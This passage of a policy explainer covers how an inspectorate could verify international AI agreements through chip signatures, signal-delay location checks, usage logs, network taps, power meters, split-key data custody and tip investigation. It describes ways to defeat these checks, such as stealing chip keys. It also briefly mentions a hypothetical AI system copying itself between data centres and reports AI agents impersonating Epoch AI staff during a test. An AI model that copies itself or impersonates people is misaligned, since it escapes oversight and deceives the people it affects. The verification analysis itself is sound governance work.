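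Shavit's scheme works only if the chips save accurate fingerprints, so later researchers also looked for evidence from outside the chip. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues set out six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Using national intelligence would bring back the dependence on states that an inspectorate wants to avoid.

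The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues describes a scheme with two main parts. States would install single-purpose verification devices in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre that both sides had checked, which could process sensitive evidence without revealing it to either.

### How an inspectorate would check a signed report

Chip identity is the most mature of these technologies, and most of the others build on it. The maker gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips already contain such keys.

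An inspectorate would check a report in five steps:

1. It sends the chip a random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old report.
2. The chip adds the number to its report, along with a fingerprint of its own control software, and signs the result.
3. The inspectorate checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. It checks the chip's certificate, in which the maker confirms that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. The maker's authority to issue certificates rests on a master key, called the root key.
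5. It compares the software fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The last step matters because the control software determines what the chip reports. A feature called secure boot should stop a chip from starting with unapproved software.

A valid signature proves only that something holding the private key signed the report. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that Intel's servers use to sign such reports. A false report signed with one of these keys would pass every check above. Baker and colleagues give earlier examples, including a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high security rating. A government would have far more money and time than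 these researchers. Makers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, so fixing one might mean replacing millions of chips.

Chip reports also can't reveal chips that never report. If a state has 100,000 chips that report perfectly and another 20,000 that never report, the inspectorate receives the same messages as it would from an honest state with 100,000. It has to learn about the other 20,000 from factory records or satellite images.

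Manufacturers could build chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed licence. Hidden chips would soon become useless, but whoever issues the licences could switch off a country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences and the inspectorate only watches. Both versions need tamper-resistant chips, and neither covers chips already sold without the feature.

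### Measuring distance by delay

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary glass fibre and 300 in empty space. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, including the trip there and back, it is at most 400 kilometres away by glass fibre. Some links are faster than glass, so an inspectorate should use the higher speed, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

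The owner can delay a chip's response but cannot speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but never closer. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little, because the network may have been busy or the signal may have taken an indirect route. Using servers in several directions narrows the area where the chip could be, since it must be within the distance that each response time allows.

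The results are still coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A timing error of a third of a millisecond can cause an error that large. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not distinguish Johor Bahru in Malaysia from central Singapore, about 25 kilometres away, and it cannot show which building on a campus holds a chip.

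*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the private key as the main danger. An owner who extracts the key can put it in a cheap computer near the timing server. That computer can then answer on time while the chip works in another country. Without the key, it would have to forward each question to the real chip, and the extra delay would reveal the deception. The inspectorate would also need to control the timing servers, or a host government could edit the results.

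Nvidia already sells a product that estimates the location of chips, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. The system combines these data with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date.

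Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. It should help show that a cooperative customer still has its chips. A smuggler would not install it, though Nvidia might notice that the chips had never reported. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, so the results serve one government.

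### Signed usage logs

A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign certificates for their work, for example to confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. An open-source tool has offered a limited version of this since 2023. A more useful version would prevent the owner from deleting a certificate or running a job without one, which would require secure boot that nobody could secretly turn off. The inspectorate would also need a way to recognise code or data that a developer had disguised.

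If the certificates were reliable, the inspectorate could use them to account for the chips' time. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the certificates covered 6.9 million of them, the chips could perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in the remaining 300,000 chip-hours, running at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is just under the strictest limit that researchers have proposed, and gaps of that size would add up to about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. In any real data centre, repairs and idle time would account for some of the missing hours, so enforcing a strict limit would require very complete logs.

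Inspectors could also repeat parts of the declared work, as Shavit suggested, but they would need computers that both sides trusted with a developer's secrets. Repeated calculations often differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheat could try to stay within that limit.

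### Taps on network cables

During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model. A tap copies the data on the cables between them, and a computer checks whether the traffic fits the declared job. Taps could work with chips already in use. This matters because *Verification methods for international AI agreements* identifies existing hardware as an obstacle for methods that rely on new hardware features.

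But a cluster of 100,000 chips has well over 100,000 cables, and taps on the cables between racks would miss the traffic inside each rack. In Nvidia's large racks, 72 chips exchange data through internal copper connections. The strongest versions of the idea would therefore need new hardware beside the chips.

One such design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can reach. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to design or find suitable network taps.

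A simpler device would only limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. If the outside limit were 1 gigabit a second, groups training a trillion-parameter model would need about four and a half hours to exchange each update, which is 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds or minutes. The limit would hardly affect serving the model to users, because 100,000 word fragments a second take up less than 1 per cent of it.

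This idea is attractive because the inspectorate would not have to read anyone's data. But researchers have already trained smaller models while exchanging updates hundreds of times less often. If that works for the largest models, the limit would have to be much lower and might interfere with ordinary use.

### Power meters

A power meter is the easiest of these devices to understand and to buy from a supplier that the inspected state does not control. If a data centre's logs show half its chips idle for a month while the meter shows nearly full power, the logs are incomplete or something else is using the electricity.

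An inspectorate can learn much less from the meter about the type of work. In large training runs, thousands of chips pause and restart together. Meta reported when it released Llama 3 that this could make a data centre's power demand swing by tens of megawatts. An inspectorate could look for such swings, but operators have a good reason to smooth them out because the swings strain the grid. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state's work will be difficult to classify from power use alone if the state is trying to cheat. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what known jobs look like on the meter.

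A developer could also blame a gap on inefficient code. If the declared job should have used 6 megawatts and the site drew 9, the extra 3 could have been wasted by the declared job or used to power a secret run. To tell the difference, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently a job can run on a particular cluster. Baker and colleagues treat producing that estimate as an unsolved research problem.

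| Mechanism | What it measures | State in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Which chip is answering | Built into current Nvidia AI chips | Relies on the maker's root key |
| Signal delay | How far away the chip can be | In commercial use, on a small share of chips | A stolen key can fake the location |
| Signed usage logs | Which code, data and model the chip used | Limited tools | Chips are not secure enough against a state |
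| Network taps | Data moving between chips | Designs | Traffic inside racks; no proven analysis |
| Power meters | Electricity used over time | Meters are ready, the analysis is not | Reveals little about the type of work |

### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires AI chips to report their location, but Congress may pass one within days. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

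The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Software, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's site all count as mechanisms, so the department could carry out the Act without requiring any chip to report anything. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could move chips before a scheduled audit. The criticism is fair, and the same concern is why the Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors short-notice access.

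The toughest option would require chips to report their location when they come online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's objection, at least for the basic measurement, but it is unclear whether that measurement would withstand a serious attempt to fake it.

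On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed attaching a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three of them (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is probably among them, because it was one of three under consideration in November, but it is unclear which version will pass.

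The Act would be of very little use to an international inspectorate. It covers only exported chips, and almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. It also serves American export controls, and China's government has already denounced the plan to add such measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

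### China's questions to Nvidia

China had raised a more specific fear the year before. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' plans for tracking and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

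Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained "No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that hidden access would help hackers, and that software customers choose to install differs from a control built into the chip.

China published no technical evidence, and Nvidia's denial is probably true, since finding a backdoor would ruin its sales everywhere. But Nvidia had no practical way to prove there wasn't one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a hidden circuit might need only a few thousand. Nvidia would have had to show China its designs and then prove that the factory had followed them. China also had some reason for suspicion. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch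 smugglers, though the trackers were in the packaging and servers, not in the chips. Nvidia's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers will not have reassured Beijing, because Reber's argument relied on customers having a choice.

The same dispute would arise under any agreement that relied on Nvidia's chips to report. Whoever holds the root key can certify a fake chip, and whoever approves the control software can change what real chips report. China would worry that chips in its own data centres might leak secrets or stop working, and that chips in American data centres might send validly signed reports that understated their activity. The United States would have the same two worries about Huawei's chips. In both cases the inspectorate would rely on the good faith of the state it was supposed to check.

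### Hardware that rivals could trust

Publishing the design of the security hardware would let both sides look for hidden functions. Nvidia and Huawei are very unlikely to publish the designs of whole AI chips, but a small monitoring device contains no commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues want open, well-tested designs for the security parts of AI chips too. They point out that separate devices avoid a conflict of interest, because a chip maker loses sales if it delays a product to improve security.

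An open design is useful only if the finished device matches it. In 2023 researchers in Germany and Belgium compared microscope images of four chips with their design files, which colleagues had secretly altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the alterations, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. This suggests making monitoring devices with older, larger circuits. Such circuits would be far too slow for training AI but fast enough to sign meter readings.

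Dismantling a device destroys it, so inspectors cannot take apart every one. They could let each side pick devices at random from a batch to dismantle, then install the rest. If 1 per cent of a batch has been secretly altered, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered device. At an illustrative $500 each, 300 monitoring devices would cost $150,000, while 300 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. Random dismantling is much less likely to catch a single altered device meant for one important site, so neither side should know in advance where a device will go.

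American and Chinese engineers could also build the devices together. This would give both governments a reason to accept the results, and each team would watch the other during manufacture. Joint manufacture would not protect a device during its years in a data centre that one side controls, so the inspectorate would need seals, cameras and surprise visits, much as the IAEA does for its own equipment. A joint team might also overlook a weakness that neither side knew about.

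Buying separate devices from rival suppliers requires less cooperation. An inspectorate could put an American meter and a Chinese meter on the same power line and compare the readings. If the readings match, they could be false only if both makers had falsified them by the same amount, which is hard to imagine when their governments are rivals. If the readings differ, the inspectorate would know that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault, so a third meter from a neutral country would help.

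Using two rival suppliers works better for meters than for network taps, because a meter records little that is secret, while a tap on a training cluster can capture pieces of the model. An American developer would not want a Chinese tap there, even alongside an American one. The cluster's owner would at least need to be able to read every outgoing message, without being able to alter it, and confirm that it was too short to carry a model.

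Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could take over the power to approve the chips' control software if the chip maker's signing key were cancelled. An inspectorate with that power could change how chips behave in every member state, which few governments would accept. The agreement could instead require signatures from the United States, China and the inspectorate before any chip accepted new software. No single party could then secretly change what the chips report, but any of the three could block an urgent security fix.

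## Who should hold the hardware data, and who may read it?

Reports from chips, meters and cameras would help an inspectorate, but they could also help a business rival, a spy or an air force. An agreement would therefore have to settle who stores the data, who holds the keys and who may read it.

### What the data could reveal

A usage log can expose a developer's research plans. Suppose it shows one job running on 50,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, that is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a competitor could estimate the size of the next model and roughly when it will be ready. A large job that stops after three days suggests that something went wrong.

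Armed forces have more to lose. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it. Even a power meter, which doesn't record the content of a job, could show that a defence ministry's data centre became unusually busy two nights before an operation.

A register of chips by building would also be a list of targets for attackers. Iranian nuclear sites were bombed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that checks based on signal delay would reveal less because they are so coarse. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would limit what inspectors and sensors pick up by accident.

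### How three organisations handle their data

The IAEA, the OPCW and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) have divided custody of data differently. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Headquarters and regional offices; some design documents stay in the state | Headquarters, the state's national authority or a locked store at the plant | A data centre in Vienna |
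| Who reads it | Staff who need it; member states get reports | Staff who need it; all members get declarations | Every member state |
| Who judges | Staff, then the Board | Staff report facts, then members decide | Each member state |
| What has gone wrong | Leaked reports and Iran's accusations | Two inspectors broke the rules | Russian stations stopped sending data |

### IAEA cameras and Iran's accusations

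Many IAEA cameras, radiation sensors and electronic seals send their data straight to Vienna or a regional office. This saves inspectors trips and reveals failing equipment early, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency's systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025. They helped it keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine, where the war limited inspectors' access.

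Under an older set of safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), IAEA staff may disclose secrets only to the Director General and to authorised colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lets companies ask that information they normally keep secret "not be transmitted physically to the IAEA", in which case inspectors can read it in the United States.

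Iran has long complained that this protection is inadequate. In February 2021, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2021) wrote to the agency about an "urgent need" to address Iran's concerns over confidential information. On 6 November 2026, Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had accused Rafael Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies. The agency did not immediately respond. Nine days later, Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman had blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks of IAEA reports to Western media.

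The complaint about leaked reports is well founded. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) shows that the Associated Press saw a confidential report on Iran on 13 November, the day the agency circulated it. But the agency sends these reports to its member states, so any of dozens of governments could have leaked it. The reports also contain findings, not camera footage. No public evidence supports Eslami's separate charge, but the agency would find it hard to disprove unless it could show an outsider a complete record of who had opened Iran's files.

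### The OPCW and the Douma leak

The OPCW has the most detailed rules of the three. OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels, and the highest covers samples, site plans and lists of a company's customers. Staff must record the date and time whenever someone opens a confidential file, and must store files under codes that hide the name of the plant. Copying a file at the highest level normally requires the consent of a second, senior person. A state may classify the information it supplies but may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

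The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also requires that a state get 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gains access to confidential information about that state. If a state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate promptly. The organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, and an AI developer with billions of dollars at stake would be hard to persuade to accept such a clause.

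In May 2019 a website published an unofficial assessment that challenged the OPCW's findings on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) examined whether two inspectors had broken these rules. It found that "Inspector A", who wrote the assessment, had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders, given university professors a USB drive containing files from the highest confidentiality level, and exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account. It also found that "Inspector B" had kept discussing secret material with staff after leaving the organisation. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people but could not prove who had sent the assessment to the website, partly because both men refused to cooperate.

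The OPCW responded with compulsory training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its rules. These steps did not settle the political argument, since supporters of Syria and Russia called the two men whistleblowers. Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW (2020) sent a list of questions about the inquiry and asked the OPCW to publish them. One weakness of the inquiry was that the Director-General chose the investigators and his deputy supervised them. An AI inspectorate should let a body outside its management appoint such investigators.

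### The test-ban data centre

The CTBTO takes almost the opposite approach. Its data centre in Vienna collects measurements from more than 300 stations and sends them to member states in both raw and analysed form, so no government can complain that the staff kept evidence from it. The data belong to the members, and each makes "the final judgement" on a suspicious event, according to the CTBTO.

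However, a government without seismologists can do little with its right to raw data. The CTBTO (2026) is therefore trying to equip each of the 187 signatory states to analyse the data itself. Until it succeeds, many governments will rely on the data centre's analysis or on a friendly state's.

Sharing data also means that a state can't hide when it withholds measurements. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test at Nyonoksa released radiation, and within days several Russian stations stopped transmitting. Russia said that sending data was voluntary because the treaty has not entered into force.

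The CTBTO's system would be a poor model for usage logs. A usage log could reveal far more of its host's secrets than a seismometer does, and nobody can recall a log once 187 governments have copied it. National totals are less sensitive, so an AI inspectorate could give every member the number of chips each state has declared, much as the OPCW routinely shares declarations.

### Four ways to store AI data

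| Option | Can the inspectorate read the data if the state objects? | What could a thief take from the inspectorate? |
|---|---|---|
| On site under seal | No | Nothing |
| Held by the inspectorate | Yes | Everything |
| Split key | Yes, if enough other parties agree | Encrypted records |
| Fingerprints only | No, but it can detect altered records | Short codes |

If data is kept on site, the host state can refuse to hand it over. A seal can show that someone has opened the container, but it can't prevent such a refusal. In February 2021, Iran let some IAEA cameras keep recording on condition that the recordings stayed in Iran. It said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and erase them if it did not. The sanctions stayed, Iran did not hand over the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras.

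If the inspectorate holds the data, it can act quickly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that developers send a central body confidential lists of all the hardware in each data centre, including chips, memory, network equipment and cooling. Krawec thinks confidentiality would make developers more willing to take part, but rates the idea's feasibility as low because no such body exists. The body would also attract spies. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters. Spies would have reason to put far more effort into stealing a store of logs from both American and Chinese developers.

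Fingerprints would protect the logs and need little storage. Every hour, a device would turn the site's log into a 32-byte code, the fingerprint, and send only that to the inspectorate. A year of fingerprints from 100 sites would take up about 28 megabytes. If a question arose later, the state would produce the log, and the inspectorate would recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the log had been changed. The device must mix a secret random number into each log first. Otherwise, if a log contained only a chip count, a thief could calculate the fingerprint for every likely count and find the match. Fingerprints cannot show that a log was true when the device recorded it, and they don't help if the state says it has lost the log.

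Splitting a key among several parties avoids giving any one of them control. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One party gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. Using a curve that takes three points to determine would require three parties. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that having too few points reveals nothing about the key.

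It would probably be best for the inspectorate to hold meter readings and chip registers itself, because it needs them every day, and for the detailed logs to stay on site in encrypted form. The inspectorate would keep a second encrypted copy of the logs in case the site's copy disappeared. Cryptographic fingerprints would show whether the two copies still matched.

### A request under the split-key system

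Suppose the United States, China, the inspectorate, Switzerland and Brazil each hold a share of every key to an American site's logs. Any three of the five can together unlock a log. Each day's log has its own key, so unlocking one leaves the others locked.

The jobs that the site has declared should draw 6 megawatts, but for three weeks its meter has shown 9. The request would then go through five steps:

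1. The inspectorate asks the United States for an explanation and allows it a week.
2. If the answer is inadequate, the inspectorate sends all five parties a request. It names the site, the 21 days and one question: how much computing was not covered by a signed certificate?
3. Each party checks whether the request fits the agreement. They do not vote on whether the United States has cheated.
4. Three parties agree. Each uses its share to do part of the decryption inside a computer that all sides have checked, such as the mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The full key never exists in one place, so nobody can copy it.
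5. The computer releases only the answer and records the question.

Suppose uncertified work used the extra 3 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is about 2,300 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 21 days. This would exceed the strictest limit researchers have proposed, 10²⁴, but would be only about 0.3 per cent of a limit of 10²⁷. The inspectorate can therefore judge whether the gap is serious by comparing this figure with the agreement's limit, without reading any code.

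If the United States refuses to use its share, any three of the other four can still unlock the logs. If Switzerland refuses as well, China, Brazil and the inspectorate must all agree, or the logs stay locked. Requiring four shares would protect secrets better, but then the United States and one ally could block every request.

Members should agree in advance on a consequence for a state that blocks a request. The simplest would be to count all the unexplained computing as training. An honest state with a military secret could then keep the secret and accept a smaller allowance. This works only if the limit is generous. Under a strict limit, the unexplained computing alone would put the state in violation, so a refusal should instead lead to an inspection of the site within days.

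Three parties could also conspire to read the logs. They would need the encrypted logs as well as their shares, so the inspectorate should never send copies to the governments that hold shares. Its own staff would still be a risk, because the inspectorate has both a share and a copy.

### Who may ask, and for what?

The agreement should allow the data to be used only for checking compliance. The United States, for instance, could not search Chinese logs to enforce its export controls. The case is harder if a log reveals smuggled chips. If the agreement requires states to register every chip, the inspectorate should report the unregistered ones to all members at once, without privately warning any government. If registration isn't required, the inspectorate should follow the OPCW's rule that inspectors do not record unrelated information they happen to see.

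The inspectorate should log every query, as the OPCW does, but a log only records that an inspector opened a file, not that he later gave it to a professor on a USB drive, as in the Douma case. Analysts should therefore query the records through a secure computer that returns answers but doesn't allow downloads. Someone must also review each analyst's questions together, because an analyst who asks for the total computing in two halls, and then for the computing in one of them, can subtract to find the figure for the other, which may be the military one.

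The inspected state will want to see the query log, but giving it a copy right away would reveal which site the analysts suspect. An auditor from a third country could read the log immediately, and the state could see it when the case closes or after a year, whichever comes first. Any AI model that helps with the analysis should run on the inspectorate's own computers. The IAEA already does this with an offline chatbot. An AI inspectorate has a stronger reason to do so, because the company selling the model might be under inspection.

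### How long should the data last?

Under the OPCW's rules, information stays classified indefinitely unless the state that supplied it sets a limit. Keeping detailed AI logs indefinitely would be unwise, because somebody might eventually steal and decrypt them. But evidence can become useful late, as it did in Syria. A reasonable compromise would be for the inspectorate to keep detailed logs for three years, or longer if a case is open, and to keep fingerprints and monthly totals permanently. States could keep their own logs for ten years. If a whistleblower then described a secret run from five years earlier, the inspectorate could still ask the state for the log and check it against the fingerprint. Witnesses should watch the logs being deleted, though they cannot rule out a hidden copy.

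Emergencies call for faster access. If an AI system were copying itself between data centres, the inspectorate might need to know within hours which chips were running it. A second set of keys could let any two parties, including the inspectorate, open the most recent week of logs. They would have to notify the state immediately and justify the decision to all members within three days. To keep emergency requests from becoming routine, each party could have a fixed number a year. The holders should also delete their shares of these keys after a week, or the lower threshold would weaken the protection of every old log.

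A state under attack could reasonably stop reporting the locations of its chips, because an enemy might target them, but it should not be allowed to destroy existing records. Iran's bombed sites illustrate the danger of losing track of what a state holds. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the war began that February (IAEA (2026)).

A state might also leave the agreement. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and a comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and the next month it announced its withdrawal. An AI agreement should state that records from a state's years of membership remain available to answer questions about those years. The inspectorate's second copy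 would matter most here, since a departing state could wipe its own computers in minutes.

The departing state would also have reason to worry that its rivals still held shares of the keys to its logs. The agreement could allow new requests for one year after withdrawal, then require the inspectorate to delete any logs not needed for an open case. The inspectorate could not undo what the state had learned about other members from the reports it received while it belonged, which would be a good deal.

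### When the cryptography fails

An agreement may outlast the cryptography that protects its data. SIKE, an encryption method, had reached a late stage of a US government competition when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Large quantum computers would break many of the signatures and key exchanges in common use. The US standards institute published replacements in August 2024, but any of these could have a weakness too.

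The consequences depend on which method fails. If a signature method fails, forgers could create false reports and backdate them. The inspectorate can protect old reports by signing them again with a new method, but only if it does so before the old one becomes unsafe. It must also recalculate fingerprints from the original logs before the old fingerprint method becomes unsafe. If encryption fails, a thief who copied the old logs can read them, and new keys protect only new data. Shamir's splitting method does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so the shares would stay safe, but someone who can break the encryption directly doesn't need them.

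Each device should therefore sign its reports with two unrelated methods from the start, so that a forger would have to break both. It should also be able to accept a new method, with the same joint approval as any other change to its software. Replacing the devices would be slow. The IAEA has begun to replace its main electronic seal with one whose name refers to asymmetric (public-key) cryptography. According to its 2025 report, eight facilities had the new seal. An AI inspectorate should keep spare devices in storage, and agree in advance that inspectors will visit in person if a weakness appears before it can replace the devices in use.

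## How would an AI inspectorate test a tip and reach a finding?

A hidden data centre would send no hardware reports, so an inspectorate might first hear of it from a government. No AI inspectorate exists yet, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an agreement requires its members to declare every AI chip and every data centre above 5 megawatts (MW). Arland tells the inspectorate that Belmark, a rival, has secretly put 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a former steel mill. The chips would need about 21 MW and could exceed the strictest proposed limit on training within a day.

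### Recording the tip

One official, the registrar, receives the tip and tells as few colleagues as possible. The registrar first confirms through Arland's embassy that Arland sent it, because impersonation is now easy to automate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which AI agents, during another organisation's test, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

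The registrar writes down Arland's exact words and the date, and asks for original documents, because the IAEA could not have exposed the Niger forgeries from a summary. Arland then gets four questions:

- How does it know? A photograph can be old, and a defector can exaggerate.
- When did it find out? A long delay may mean that Arland chose its moment.
- Who else has the information? If Arland has told its allies, a later "confirmation" from one of them may be the same report.
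- What may the inspectorate show Belmark?

Arland may decline to answer some of these questions, and the registrar records each refusal. The registrar also writes down in advance what the inspectorate should expect to find if the tip is true, such as new cooling equipment and server deliveries. Without that record, inspectors could too easily decide afterwards that they had expected whatever they found.

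### What else could be in the mill?

A case coordinator, who also knows about the accusation, lists other explanations and what each would look like.

| Explanation | Satellite images | Electricity | Trade records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI data centre | New cooling equipment, heat day and night | Steady | AI servers, fast network switches, liquid-cooling parts |
| Bitcoin mine | Many fans, heat day and night | Steady, with pauses when power is expensive | Mining machines, few fast switches |
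| Ordinary data centre | New cooling equipment | Fairly steady | Servers without AI chips |
| Reopened steel mill | Lorries carrying steel, heat during shifts | Uneven | Rollers and furnace parts |
| False tip | Nothing new | No change | Nothing, or forged papers |

An inspectorate can use the table to decide where to spend money. Thermal images should distinguish a data centre from a steel mill but not from a Bitcoin mine, while trade records might distinguish all three.

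The coordinator also has to ask what Belmark could hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a way to evade each kind of check. For example, a state could put a data centre inside a power plant or buy equipment through shell companies. If Belmark has a chip industry, a lack of suspicious imports is only weak evidence of innocence.

### Collecting evidence without naming the accusation

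People who know which answer is expected tend to reach it. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The examiners who checked the match knew a colleague had already made it, and they agreed with it.

The coordinator therefore gives the imagery analysts six sites without saying which one matters. One is the mill, and the other five are sites whose use the inspectorate already knows, including a declared data centre, a Bitcoin mine and a working foundry. The analysts' instructions do not mention AI, and ask them only to say what they think each site is and how sure they are.

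The inspectorate can also use the known sites to measure how accurate its analysts are. Suppose that in past exercises the analysts wrote "probably a data centre" for 60 of 100 factories that held AI chips, and for 12 of 100 that did not. The same verdict on the mill would then be five times as likely if the tip is true as if it is false. Without such exercises, the analysts would have to guess how much weight to give their verdict.

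The trade analysts get a broader question that covers twenty companies importing computing equipment into Belmark, including the one that owns the mill. They look at customs data, company registers and the inspectorate's list of chip serial numbers. Banks could also help if the agreement required them to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, though shell companies would make those reports harder to use.

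Suppose the agreement already obliges Belmark to supply a list of its large grid connections, so the inspectorate can check the mill's without asking. The mill still has the 30 MW connection it had when it made steel. That would be enough for a data centre, but it fits the other explanations equally well, so it should not change anyone's mind.

Specialists working blind may miss something they would notice if they knew what to look for. The first inspectors at Tarmiya photographed a calutron plant without recognising it. Once the analysts have recorded their blind judgement, the coordinator should tell them about the tip and let them look again. Both judgements stay on file so reviewers can see what changed.

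### From 1 per cent to 67 per cent

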